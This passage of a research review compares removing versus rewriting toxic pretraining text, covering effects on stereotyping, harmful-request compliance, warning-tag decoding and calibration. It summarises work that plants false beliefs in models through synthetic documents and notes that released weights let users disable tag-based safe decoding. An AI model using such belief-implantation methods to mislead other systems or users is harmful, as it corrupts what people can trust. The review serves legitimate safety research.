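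The main result would be the share of facts retained, as in the company experiment, with the size-matched model as the baseline. If the raw model answered 40% of the questions about planted toxic facts, the rewritten model 32% and the size-matched model 2%, rewriting would have retained 30/38, or about 79%, of what the raw model learned. The share could exceed 100% if plain, civil sentences are easier to learn from than abusive ones. A fifth model, trained on three rewrites of each passage, would test whether extra versions recover some of the lost facts.

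This experiment would be inexpensive. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 170 hours on one H100 at the speed that Langlais and colleagues achieved. Training each of the four models three times, to measure the variation between runs, would take about 2,000 H100-hours and cost around $6,000 at $3 an hour. Writing and checking the toxic passages would probably cost more than the training.

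## Which leaves a better-behaved model, removal or rewriting?

Removal did more to reduce stereotyping, and rewriting did more to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, but these results come from different models and kinds of rewriting. In small models, deleting offensive sentences clearly reduced stereotyping, while rewriting them in civil language barely did. In a larger model, adding recontextualised web pages led to fewer harmful answers than training on only the safest pages. Another study reports that models write far fewer insults after fine-tuning on rewritten hate speech, but it did not test removal.

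### Stereotypes in small models

Trhlik and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained a small model similar to BERT on the BabyLM corpus and on three altered copies of it. They rewrote the flagged sentences (3.39% of the corpus) to be civil in one copy and removed them from another. The third copy was a control that kept the flagged sentences but left out the same number of harmless ones, to show the effect of shrinking the corpus. Each training run took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for a standard BERT.

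The rewriter was Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. It received lists of flagged sentences without the surrounding text and had to remove the toxicity without changing the meaning. Trhlik and colleagues discarded the 0.42% of sentences that it could not make civil. That is about 840 sentences if the percentage refers to flagged sentences, or about one flagged sentence in eight if it refers to the whole corpus. Either way, the share is far below the 40% of ParaDetox sentences for which crowd workers produced no acceptable version. Llama therefore probably rewrote many sentences that have no faithful civil version, either keeping a hateful claim in politer words or changing the claim.

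The experiment measured stereotyping with two tests. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one that contradicts or avoids it, and counts how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence. StereoSet does the same with different completions of a sentence. In both tests, a model with no preference scores 50 and a model that always prefers the stereotype scores 100. The bias score is the average of the two test scores.

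The performance score is the average of the model's scores on three other tests. BLiMP tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The BLiMP supplement covers questions and dialogue. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world through matching situations with statements that fit them.

| Change to the corpus | Stereotyping | Performance |
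|---|---|---|
| Flagged sentences rewritten | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Flagged sentences removed | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
| As many harmless sentences removed | Fell less than with flagged sentences removed | Slightly lower |

The paper plots these results as training curves and describes the differences only in words, so their exact size is uncertain. In the control, removing harmless sentences lowered performance as much as removing toxic ones but did not reduce stereotyping as much, so the benefit of removal did not come from having less text.

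The control also rules out the possibility that removing toxic sentences lowered bias only by making the language model slightly worse. Better language models tend to be more biased, perhaps because a model has to learn a stereotype before it can favor it. Across nine BabyLM models, the correlation between performance and bias was 0.83. But the two models trained on shortened corpora performed about equally well, and the one without the toxic sentences was less biased. The same correlation may have hidden part of the benefit of rewriting, because the rewritten corpus produced a slightly better language model.

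The small differences could be due to chance. Trhlik and colleagues do not report repeated training runs for removal or rewriting. They report them only for a different experiment, in which they added gender-swapped copies of sentences, and those results varied little across four random seeds. The choice of test sentences adds uncertainty too. On a test with 1,500 pairs, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The clear fall in bias after removal is therefore more trustworthy than the slight changes after rewriting.

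### Why civil wording left the stereotypes in place

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that rewriting may have brought Llama's own style and biases into the corpus, a problem that a later section covers. A simpler explanation is that they told Llama to preserve the meaning, and in many hateful sentences the meaning is the stereotype. For example, a polite rewrite that preserved the meaning of the invented sentence "Those morons from the north bank steal everything" would still say that people from the north bank steal.

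| Treatment | What the model reads | Link between the north bank and theft |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nothing | Gone |
| Plain rewriting | "People from the north bank steal a lot." | Kept |
| Recontextualising | "A commenter accused people from the north bank of stealing. He gave no evidence, and such accusations are unfair to them." | Mentioned and disputed |

A test such as CrowS-Pairs measures this link between a group and a trait, not whether the model uses insults. A rewrite that makes the text civil but keeps its meaning should therefore do little to improve the score. On this view, the disappointing result shows that Llama followed its instructions.

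One more copy of the corpus would help decide between the explanations. In this copy, Llama would rewrite as many harmless sentences as there are toxic ones and leave the toxic ones alone. If bias rose, the way Llama writes would be at least part of the cause. If bias stayed the same, the surviving stereotypes would be the better explanation.

The experiment has limited relevance to chatbots because the model fills in hidden words rather than holding conversations, and the tests do not measure insults. Trhlik and colleagues found that such models are a reasonable stand-in for BERT. When they applied the same bias-reducing techniques to both, the changes in bias and performance correlated at 0.98. But those techniques were applied to trained models and did not include removal or rewriting. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising methods, then testing those methods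 on larger ones.

### The 2026 BabyLM corpus

The findings about toxicity have already changed the widely used BabyLM corpus. The organisers of BabyLM, which is also a yearly competition to train good models on little text, released a detoxified corpus for 2026. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Models trained on the old corpus could produce hate speech, which made long exchanges with a "teacher" model difficult in the 2025 competition. Analysis by Trhlik and colleagues then showed that the corpus contained more toxic and hateful sentences than BERT's training data.

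The call for papers says that the new detoxified corpus follows the procedure of Trhlik and colleagues, but they tested two procedures with different results. Neither the call nor the competition's website, BabyLM Challenge (2026), specifies whether the organisers rewrote the flagged sentences or dropped them. The difference matters because researchers use the corpus to study how children could learn a language. If the organisers rewrote the sentences, about one sentence in thirty may be Llama's wording instead of a person's, and the stereotypes may remain.

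### Harmful requests in a larger model

Maini and colleagues tested a different behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They pretrained versions of the model on different text, then fine-tuned them all to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The versions then looked about equally safe. Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, they next fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

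In the table below, the safest pages are those with a harm score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and each row below that one adds something to the text in the row above. Maini and colleagues give benchmark results only for refusals and ethics articles together. The average covers nine benchmarks, including MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer choices.

| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests | Benchmark average | TriviaQA | MMLU |
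|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus recontextualised pages (scores 1 to 3) | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% | 28.7% |
| Plus refusal dialogues (from scores 4 and 5) | 25.1% | – | – | – |
| Plus articles about ethics | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

Removal alone made the model less safe than raw text did, and adding recontextualised pages made it safer than either. Maini and colleagues attribute the first result to the fact that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The evidence is moderate. If the test had 500 requests, the difference between 38.8% and 43.8% would have a standard error of about 3 points, before counting any variation between training runs. The 10.2-point gap between removal and recontextualising is much harder to explain by the choice of requests.

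This form of removal is also much stricter than ordinary toxicity filtering. Even "damn" is enough for a score of 1, so the filter discarded many pages that were clearly not hateful. The 10-point gain also provides little evidence about rewriting hate speech, because hate speech went into the refusal dialogues.

These figures also do not measure rudeness. A response counts as a failure if it explains how to forge a prescription and as a success if it refuses, however polite or insulting it is. The experiment therefore cannot show whether rewriting makes a model less likely to insult people.

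The type of rewriting probably matters a lot. Many recontextualised pages explain why a subject is sensitive or an act is harmful, much as a good refusal does, so a model trained on them practises giving such explanations. A plain civil rewrite of a page about forging prescriptions would provide no such practice, and might even make the instructions easier to learn. Maini and colleagues did not train a model on plain rewrites, so the benefit could come mostly from the added moral commentary rather than the civil tone.

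Knowledge barely changed. The benchmark averages were within a point of each other, and the MMLU scores were only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on TriviaQA, the most relevant test of whether rewritten pages preserve facts, were slightly lower with the recontextualised pages than without them.

A model can also look safe by refusing everything. To check for this, Maini and colleagues gave the models 300 harmless requests on alarming subjects, and the safety-trained model was no less helpful than the ordinary one. However, they mention in their introduction that unnecessary refusals were a modest drawback.

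### Keeping harmful passages with a tag

The safest model in the study was also trained on harmful passages, with a warning tag inserted at random positions. The tags amounted to 5% of each passage's length, which worked better in Maini and colleagues' tests than 3% or 10%. Safe passages never contained the tag, so the model learned to associate it only with harmful text.

A method that Maini and colleagues call SafeBeam uses the probability the model assigns to the tag to steer the model while it writes. The software keeps several unfinished versions of the answer. At each step, it extends them and calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely and, from the rest, keeps the versions whose text is most probable.

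With the tags and SafeBeam, the model complied with 8.4% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with 20.0% for the best version in the table. Introducing the tag only during fine-tuning gave a rate of about 30%. These results support keeping some harmful text under a label instead of rewriting all of it. However, SafeBeam requires control over how the model generates text. If a developer releases the model's parameters, users can turn SafeBeam off.

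### When in training to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same kind of model and the same rewritten data. They pretrained each model on 600 billion tokens, beginning with only the safest text. They added the recontextualised pages, refusals and ethics articles from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Never adding them is equivalent to removal. They also trained versions with and without the warning tags.

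Right after pretraining, with ordinary text generation, the removal model was the least safe of the four, and the models that received the new material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the model that started at 20% did best. With SafeBeam, the model that received the new material from the beginning did best, probably because it had all of pretraining to learn what the tag means.

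Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general knowledge before training on the safety material. But a model that starts on that material earlier also trains on more of it, so the experiment changes timing and quantity together. They answer that more material did not consistently make the models safer, which shows that quantity isn't the whole explanation. The error bars come from five rounds of sampling answers, so they do not measure how much retraining the models would change the results.

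They also trained a linear probe on each model's final layer and measured how well it separated safe text from harmful text. Starting earlier improved the separation slightly without the tags and much more with them. The 4chan experiments raised the possibility that recontextualised text could teach a model the concept of toxicity without the toxic wording. If these results for harmful text in general also hold for toxic text, recontextualised text teaches the concept only weakly, and labelled originals teach it better.

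The effect on knowledge is confusing. The second column of the table gives the number of pretraining tokens remaining when the new material was introduced.

| Start of the safety material | Tokens remaining | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| After 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| After 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

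TriviaQA scores doubled when the rewritten material was included from the start. Without TriviaQA, the averages in the first and last rows would be almost equal, at 41.3% and 41.1%. The doubling is a reason to investigate further, but it is not yet good evidence that rewriting preserved facts that removal lost. In the earlier study, adding recontextualised pages slightly lowered the TriviaQA score. The scores there were also much higher, about 35% for a similar model trained on only the safest pages, so the two studies must have run the test differently. If the follow-up gave the models fewer example answers, part of the gain may reflect practice with questions and answers, which the dialogues in the new material would provide.

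### Insults after fine-tuning on rewritten hate speech

Shao and colleagues tested how often models generate toxic text. They used HSPD, their pipeline of a prompt, a toxic model and a ranking, to rewrite a collection of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, then fine-tuned existing models on the rewrites. They prompted the models with statements about social groups from ToxiGen and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Detoxify.

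Each table cell gives the result before and after fine-tuning. The disability prompts test a category missing from the rewritten text. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, LLaMA2-7B, predicts the continuations, and variety is the number of different two-word sequences relative to length.

| Model | Toxicity probability, same categories | Toxicity probability, disability | MMLU | Perplexity | Variety |
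|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.40 → 0.19 | 31.8% → 30.8% | 17.5 → 21.5 | 0.43 → 0.22 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.18 | 40.9% → 38.6% | 7.5 → 18.4 | 0.41 → 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 0.84 → 0.19 | 34.1% → 32.8% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 0.42 → 0.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 0.56 → 0.15 | 39.3% → 35.1% | 10.7 → 25.0 | 0.43 → 0.21 |

Toxicity in GPT2-XL fell from 0.54 to 0.18. The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 0.42, but that is the score of the best rival methods, not the untreated model. Toxicity also fell in two newer models, from 0.39 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.55 to 0.20 in Llama 3.1 8B.

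These improvements are large, and they extend to a category of insult that was not in the rewritten text. Shao and colleagues achieved them by fine-tuning each model on only 640 rewrites of up to 256 tokens each, or about 164,000 tokens at most. All of the models had already gone through ordinary pretraining on data that included plenty of toxic text. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of rewritten text can change how a pretrained model writes. The paper also recommends the rewritten text for pretraining, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a developer rewrites the toxic part of a pretraining corpus.

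GPT2-XL appears to have lost little knowledge, but its MMLU score was not far above guessing to begin with. Among the stronger models, Falcon's score fell by 4.2 points, or 29% of its advantage over guessing, and the two newer models each lost about 3 points. Fine-tuning on any 640 short texts about social groups might cause the same loss, so rewriting may not be the cause.

Variety fell by between 40% and 51%, and this could itself lower the toxicity probability. If each continuation is toxic with probability p, and n continuations are independent of each other, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is

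P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For P = 0.54 and n = 25, each continuation's chance of being toxic, p, is about 3%. If the continuations became so alike that 25 were equivalent to only 12 independent ones, P would fall to about 0.31 even though p stayed the same. This is only an illustration, because variety is not a direct count of independent attempts, but lower variety could explain some of the fall to 0.18.

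Counting words is a check that doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Shao and colleagues listed 50 word stems typical of the hate speech collection, and these became 40% less frequent in GPT2-XL's continuations, while the toxicity probability fell by 67%. The word count probably understates the change, because the list includes harmless words such as "just" and "think". The model seems to have become less abusive, but by an uncertain amount.

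Fine-tuning did not necessarily make LLaMA2-7B less prejudiced. One prompt contains a hostile claim about women who sleep with trans women, and in one case the fine-tuned model politely agreed, continuing with "that's how I see it". A toxicity classifier is likely to pass such a sentence, just as the civil rewrites in the BabyLM corpus could pass a classifier and still contain the stereotype.

It is also unclear how much the pipeline's details matter. For GPT2-XL, rewrites from the prompt alone lowered the toxicity probability only to 0.48, and adding the toxic model lowered it to 0.26. But for OPT and Falcon, rewrites from the prompt alone lowered it to 0.19 and 0.18, close to the full pipeline's 0.16 and 0.13. For LLaMA2, ordinary contrastive decoding did slightly better than HSPD (0.15 versus 0.16).

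The most important missing test is a comparison between rewriting and a fair alternative. Removing the toxic sentences from a collection of hate speech leaves almost nothing, so the nearest equivalent to removal is to fine-tune on 640 ordinary civil texts. That might work well, since Gehman and colleagues roughly halved GPT-2's chance of a toxic continuation by training it further on non-toxic documents. UniDetox, a rival method that also fine-tunes on artificial text meant to detoxify a model, reached only 0.42 on GPT2-XL, so the choice of text matters. Without the comparison, nobody can tell whether rewritten hate speech detoxifies a model better than civil text that was never hateful.

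### Why the studies disagree

The studies changed the text in different ways and then looked for different kinds of bad behaviour.

| Study | Rewriting | Removal | Behaviour tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and colleagues | Plain, same meaning | Flagged sentences, 3.39% | Preference for stereotypes | Removal better |
| Maini and colleagues | Recontextualising | Every page with any sign of harm | Compliance with harmful requests | Rewriting better |
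| Sam and colleagues | Recontextualising, plus refusals and ethics articles | The same strict filter | Compliance with harmful requests | Rewriting with the additions better |
| Shao and colleagues | Plain, same meaning, for fine-tuning | Not tested | Toxic continuations | Rewriting better than no treatment |

These outcomes are compatible. Plain rewriting removes abusive wording but keeps the claims, so it should reduce insults and leave stereotypes in place. Recontextualising adds an argument against harmful acts or beliefs, which should help a model refuse. Removal takes out both the insult and the stereotype, but it doesn't teach the model how to respond when a user brings up the subject.

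The results also depend on when researchers test the model. In the 4chan experiments, the model trained on clean text was the least toxic straight after pretraining but the most toxic after later treatment. Trhlik and colleagues tested their models only straight after pretraining, so the advantage they found for removal might shrink or reverse after fine-tuning. But the pattern doesn't hold for every behaviour. In the timing experiment, the model trained only on safe text was already the most willing to continue harmful requests before fine-tuning.

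Researchers could test the explanation based on kinds of rewriting with little compute by training small models on five versions of the BabyLM corpus: the original, one without the flagged sentences, one with plain rewrites, one with recontextualised versions, and one in which Llama rewrote harmless sentences instead. Four runs of each would take about 600 GPU-hours, a little more than training a standard BERT once. If the explanation is right, recontextualising should reduce stereotyping more than plain rewriting does. To test it on harmful requests, researchers would need a model that can answer them, and the simplest step would be to add plain rewrites to Maini and colleagues' comparison.

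## Does rewriting change how sure a model is, and what it trusts?

Rewriting could make a model worse at telling reliable claims from unreliable ones. Hostile wording may be a clue that a claim is doubtful, and a civil rewrite removes it. No published study seems to have measured this effect in models trained on detoxified text. Related experiments show that a model can learn to discount an unreliable source but can also absorb false claims from documents that open with a warning.

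### Measuring how sure a model is

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to an answer or claim being right. It is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

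where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

A low ECE does not make the confidence useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning has an ECE of 0, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, also penalises this kind of vagueness. It is the average squared error

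Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

where p_i is the stated probability that claim i is true, and o_i is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and the forecaster in the rainy town scores 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

If a program's confidence varies, its least confident judgments can be set aside, which isn't possible if it is equally confident about everything. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026), a program that judges the sentiment of Yelp reviews was right about 82.2% of them, but only 41.3% of those on which its confidence was below 0.6. Setting aside these low-confidence reviews, which made up 14% of the total, raised its accuracy on the rest to 88.9%.

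### An angry claim about Brexit

One 4chan exchange in Jiang and colleagues' paper is about Britain's vote to leave the European Union. A user writes that "England has 49% leftists and no leftists voted for brexit", then ends by abusing an American. In Gemini's civil version, 49% of English voters "identify as left-leaning" and "none of them voted for Brexit". The claim is false, since many Labour supporters voted to leave.

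Gemini's rewrite is as definite about left-wing voters as the original was. But a reader of the original can see that an angry stranger is probably exaggerating, while the rewrite could pass for a line from a news report. The claim about the percentage changed more, because "England has 49% leftists" sounds like a guess, while "identify as" is the language of opinion polls. The rewrite therefore seems to cite a survey that the user never mentioned.

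The GDR prompt makes this outcome likely, because it has no separate instruction for false claims, so they count as detail to keep.

If hostile posts are less reliable than sober ones, a post's tone is evidence about whether its claims are true. A rewrite that changes the tone can then preserve every claim and still lose information about which claims to believe.

### What the lost evidence is worth

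An invented example shows the size of the effect. A collection contains 900 sober claims, of which 90% are true, and 100 hostile claims, of which 60% are true. Overall, 87% are true. If a group of claims is true at rate r and a model gives each of them probability p, its Brier score on the group is

r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

A model trained on the original wording can assign a probability of 90% to sober claims and 60% to hostile ones. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.24, or 0.105. After rewriting, all the claims look alike, so a model can do no better than assign 87% to each, which gives a score of 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.1131.

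With removal, by contrast, the model trains only on the sober claims and learns to assign 90% confidence. If it later receives the hostile claims and assigns them the same confidence, its score on the whole collection is 0.114.

| Training text | Confidence in sober claims | Confidence in hostile claims | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.1050 |
| Rewritten | 87% | 87% | 0 | 0.1131 |
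| Hostile claims removed | 90% | 90% | 0.03 | 0.1140 |

The model trained on rewritten text is still calibrated on average, so its ECE does not show that its confidence is 27 points too high on hostile claims and 3 points too low on sober ones. The removal model's confidence is exactly right on sober claims and 30 points too high on hostile ones. With these numbers, removal gives the lower Brier score if fewer than 5% of later claims are hostile, and rewriting does if more are. The example assumes that unfamiliar, abusive wording does not make the removal model less confident. If it did, removal would look better.

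Correcting the confidence scores afterwards cannot repair the loss. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reports that both such corrections and fine-tuning can lower the ECE of question-answering models. But a correction that uses only the score gives every claim scored at 87% the same new score, so it cannot separate the hostile claims from the sober ones.

Rewriting adds f(1 − f)(a − b)² to the average error, where f is the hostile share and a and b are the proportions of sober and hostile claims that are true. At f = 0.03, about the flagged share of the BabyLM corpus, the added error in the example falls from 0.0081 to 0.0026, and a developer looking at average scores might never notice it. But the error on the hostile claims does not shrink, because the model would be about 89% sure of claims of which only 60% are true.

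The 90% and 60% figures are made up, and the real gap could be much smaller. Tone is an imperfect guide to accuracy, since a polite website can sell a false cure and a furious customer can accurately describe a broken brake. Toxicity classifiers also flag harmless posts in African-American English, so a model that learned to doubt text resembling what they flag would unfairly doubt those writers. Rewriting their posts may help them by removing the cue for that doubt, but it also removes their dialect.

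### Lost hedges

Rewriting can also change certainty directly, by dropping words such as "maybe". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. If c(x) is a score from 0 to 1 for how certain a text x sounds, the change in a rewrite y is

δ = c(y) − c(x)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the original. A collection's certainty distortion is the share of its texts whose certainty shifts. One of the paper's examples is the difference between writing that evidence suggests X "may cause" Y and concluding that X causes Y.

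The 4chan rewrite about electric motors lost its "maybe" and has a positive δ. Rewriting can also remove conditions. A user predicted that mining companies would move to Africa if a tax returned, but Gemini's quiz question presents the move as a fact. For the Brexit claim, δ is close to 0, so a check for lost hedges would pass it even though the warning in its tone is gone.

Some rewrites make a claim sound less certain. For example, the rewritten sentence about the bridge no longer implies that the closure is obvious. If abusive writers tend to be overconfident, making their claims sound less certain is harmless or even helpful.

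The rewards used to train rewriters do little to discourage removing hedges. Yu and Xiong give a full score for meaning to any rewrite above a similarity threshold, and deleting "maybe" from a long page will rarely push it below that threshold. A developer could calculate δ for a sample of rewrites before training anything, which would take much less work than discovering the problem in the finished model.

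Hedges in models' answers are already a poor guide to their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, though hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40.2%). The experiment did not trace this to the training text. But if rewriting removes words like "maybe" from that text, a model has fewer examples of when people express doubt.

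A rewriter can add hedges as well as remove them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples a model's answers repeatedly to estimate its confidence in each assertion, adds a matching hedge, and fine-tunes the model on the result. In one version, another model works the hedge naturally into the sentence. These hedges reflect how sure the answering model is, but to hedge a forum post, the rewriter would need to judge how reliable the writer is, which is harder.

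### Do models learn from signs of reliability?

Losing the cue matters only if a model would have used it, and two experiments from 2023 suggest that a model might. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model groups sources into "personas" by shared features, such as a formal style, and that one persona consists of sources that are usually right. If this is correct, rewriting an unreliable post in sober prose moves it into the group of sources that are usually right.

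Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On 164 questions about unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. The facts in the training data could not have helped with the test questions, so the training seems to have changed which kind of source the model imitated. But Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in this test, so the model could have just learned to say "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

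They also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic written by invented agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and some agents nearly always used the true one. When the truthful agents were consistent across operators, the model correctly predicted that a new truthful agent would also be right about an operator that agent hadn't used in the training data. When different agents were truthful about different operators, the model didn't generalize this way. The setup labeled every equation with its agent's name, though, whereas a model trained on web text has to infer the source from clues such as tone.

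Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a cue can affect what a model learns during training. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up ones and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text:

- **Definitions**, such as a statement that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters.
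- **Questions and answers** about the people behind the made-up names. These always agreed with the definitions under one tag and never with those under the other.

They then fine-tuned the model only on new definitions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new names better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The model had learned to take in more from one source than from the other, although the tags had no meaning of their own.

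The difference was small but held up across 20 runs. It became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones. It also depended on how consistently the tag predicted the truth, which is a problem for tone because tone is a much noisier signal. When the researchers asked directly whom a made-up name stood for, definitions under a completely new tag worked better than those under the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained.

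Later evidence points the other way. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that presented a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 40,000 documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They count a model as believing a claim if it applies the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and sticks to it when challenged. The models met this standard for most claims, but not for some that flatly contradicted basic knowledge.

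To test the effect of credibility, researchers edited the documents to make the people and institutions in them famous or fictional, or to remove them. This did not affect belief in the documents' claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests. That edit also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear, but the result hints that an expert-sounding style makes a claim more likely to be believed. If so, rewriting forum posts as formal prose may strengthen belief in their claims as well as hide signs that they are unreliable.

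They also put a notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version identified the false parts. The notices weakened belief in the most absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. When asked, the models could easily tell from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy, but they did not apply that ability while learning.

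These results conflict less than they seem to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained their model on many examples where a tag predicted whether a definition was useful. Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever the model had already learned about warnings, then repeated one claim in thousands of documents. A false claim from a forum may appear only a few times in a corpus and be contradicted many times, so a model is less likely to learn it as true. Neither experiment tested hostile tone. Together they suggest that a cue affects learning when it repeatedly predicts the truth in the corpus, and that its plain meaning is not enough.

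### Reliability cues in the prompt

Users and search tools can also give models hostile or doubtful text after training. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and counted how often the models' answers agreed with each passage. Adding references or making the tone more neutral did not make models agree with a passage more often, and sometimes made them agree less often. Adding a line stating that the text was about the question increased agreement considerably. These models date from 2023, but the result is a reason not to assume that models judge style as people do.

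Newer models respond to explicit labels. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped the trust ratings on pieces of evidence without changing the evidence. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the fact-checking model's confidence rose or fell with the ratings, as it should. But the swap sometimes also reversed a verdict from "supports" to "refutes" or vice versa, which is a mistake because lower trust in a source justifies more doubt but not the opposite conclusion.

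Ignoring a bad source completely is harder. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source to summarise and instructed them to disregard the unreliable one. No model fully did so, and 43% of one set of Llama 3.3's summaries contained traces of the unreliable source. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) likewise found that a model's confidence did not reflect how unreliable its evidence was.

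*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark called Learn2Discern that separates two causes of such failures. A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or it may judge correctly but make too little use of that judgement. The ignored notices in the false documents look like examples of the second cause. Rewriting would make misjudgements more common, because it removes a cue to the source's reliability.

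### The missing measurement

Jiang and colleagues report toxicity, quiz accuracy and variety for their rewritten text, but not calibration, which can't be inferred from accuracy. For example, in *Recycling the Web* (2025), a model trained partly on rewritten pages scored 26.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model with that score is well calibrated if it gives each of the four options about a quarter of the probability, but very badly calibrated if it is 90% sure of every answer.

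Some related work measures calibration. The sentiment classifier in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* had an expected calibration error of 0.056 on clearly positive or negative human text and a lower error on AI paraphrases, but it was not trained on the paraphrases. *Fill In The Gaps* (2024) used a language model to write extra examples that correct a classifier's overconfidence. Neither paper shows what happens when civil versions replace hostile text in a corpus.

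Researchers could test this by planting invented claims in the training corpus, as in the proposed test of factual knowledge. They would put 2,000 claims about fictional towns in hostile posts and 2,000 in sober ones. Half the claims of each kind would also have official records in the corpus. These would confirm 90% of the sober claims and 60% of the hostile ones and contradict the rest, so the model could learn that tone predicts truth. After training, the researchers would ask the model how likely each claim without a record in the corpus is to be true, and score its answers against hidden records with the same proportions.

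The most informative result would be the difference between the model's average confidence in the sober claims and in the hostile ones. A model that makes full use of tone should show a gap of about 30 points after training on the originals and none after training on the rewrites. If the gap is close to zero even with the originals, there is no gap for rewriting to remove. A control corpus in which sober and hostile claims are right equally often would show whether the model distrusts hostile text for some other reason.

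Every model should also judge new hostile posts placed in the prompt, because a model trained after the planted posts were removed has not seen them. The competing claims should be equally plausible so that only the cue differs, as in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which tests how the source sways a model when facts conflict. The models should have at least a billion parameters, because smaller ones showed no clear effect in the experiments with random tags.

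### Putting the cue back

A developer who wants civil text without losing the evidence could attach a label, such as "forum post, originally abusive". The pipeline already scores each text for toxicity, so the label would add only a few tokens. In the invented example, a model that made full use of the label would return to a Brier score of 0.105.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that even meaningless tags affected what their model absorbed, which supports this idea. The main reason to doubt it is that the notices failed. A label will probably work only if the corpus also contains enough fact-checks, corrections or reference articles to show that labelled claims are wrong more often. The earlier experiments with labelled pretraining don't settle the question, because they tested whether a model avoids toxic wording, not whether it discounts what toxic posts claim.

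Naming the source may be better than describing its tone, because it is less likely to penalise a reliable writer who swears or whose dialect a classifier misreads. The rewriter could also build the attribution into the sentence, as in "A 4chan user claimed that no left-wing voters backed Brexit." This sentence is civil, needs no special marker and is accurate even though the claim it reports is false.

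Labelling or attributing a rewrite doesn't teach a model what hostility looks like. If a user later pastes in an angry post, which will have no label, a model trained only on civil versions will have had little chance to learn how much to believe it. Keeping a small share of the originals beside their labelled rewrites would give the model examples of both the hostile and the civil wording.

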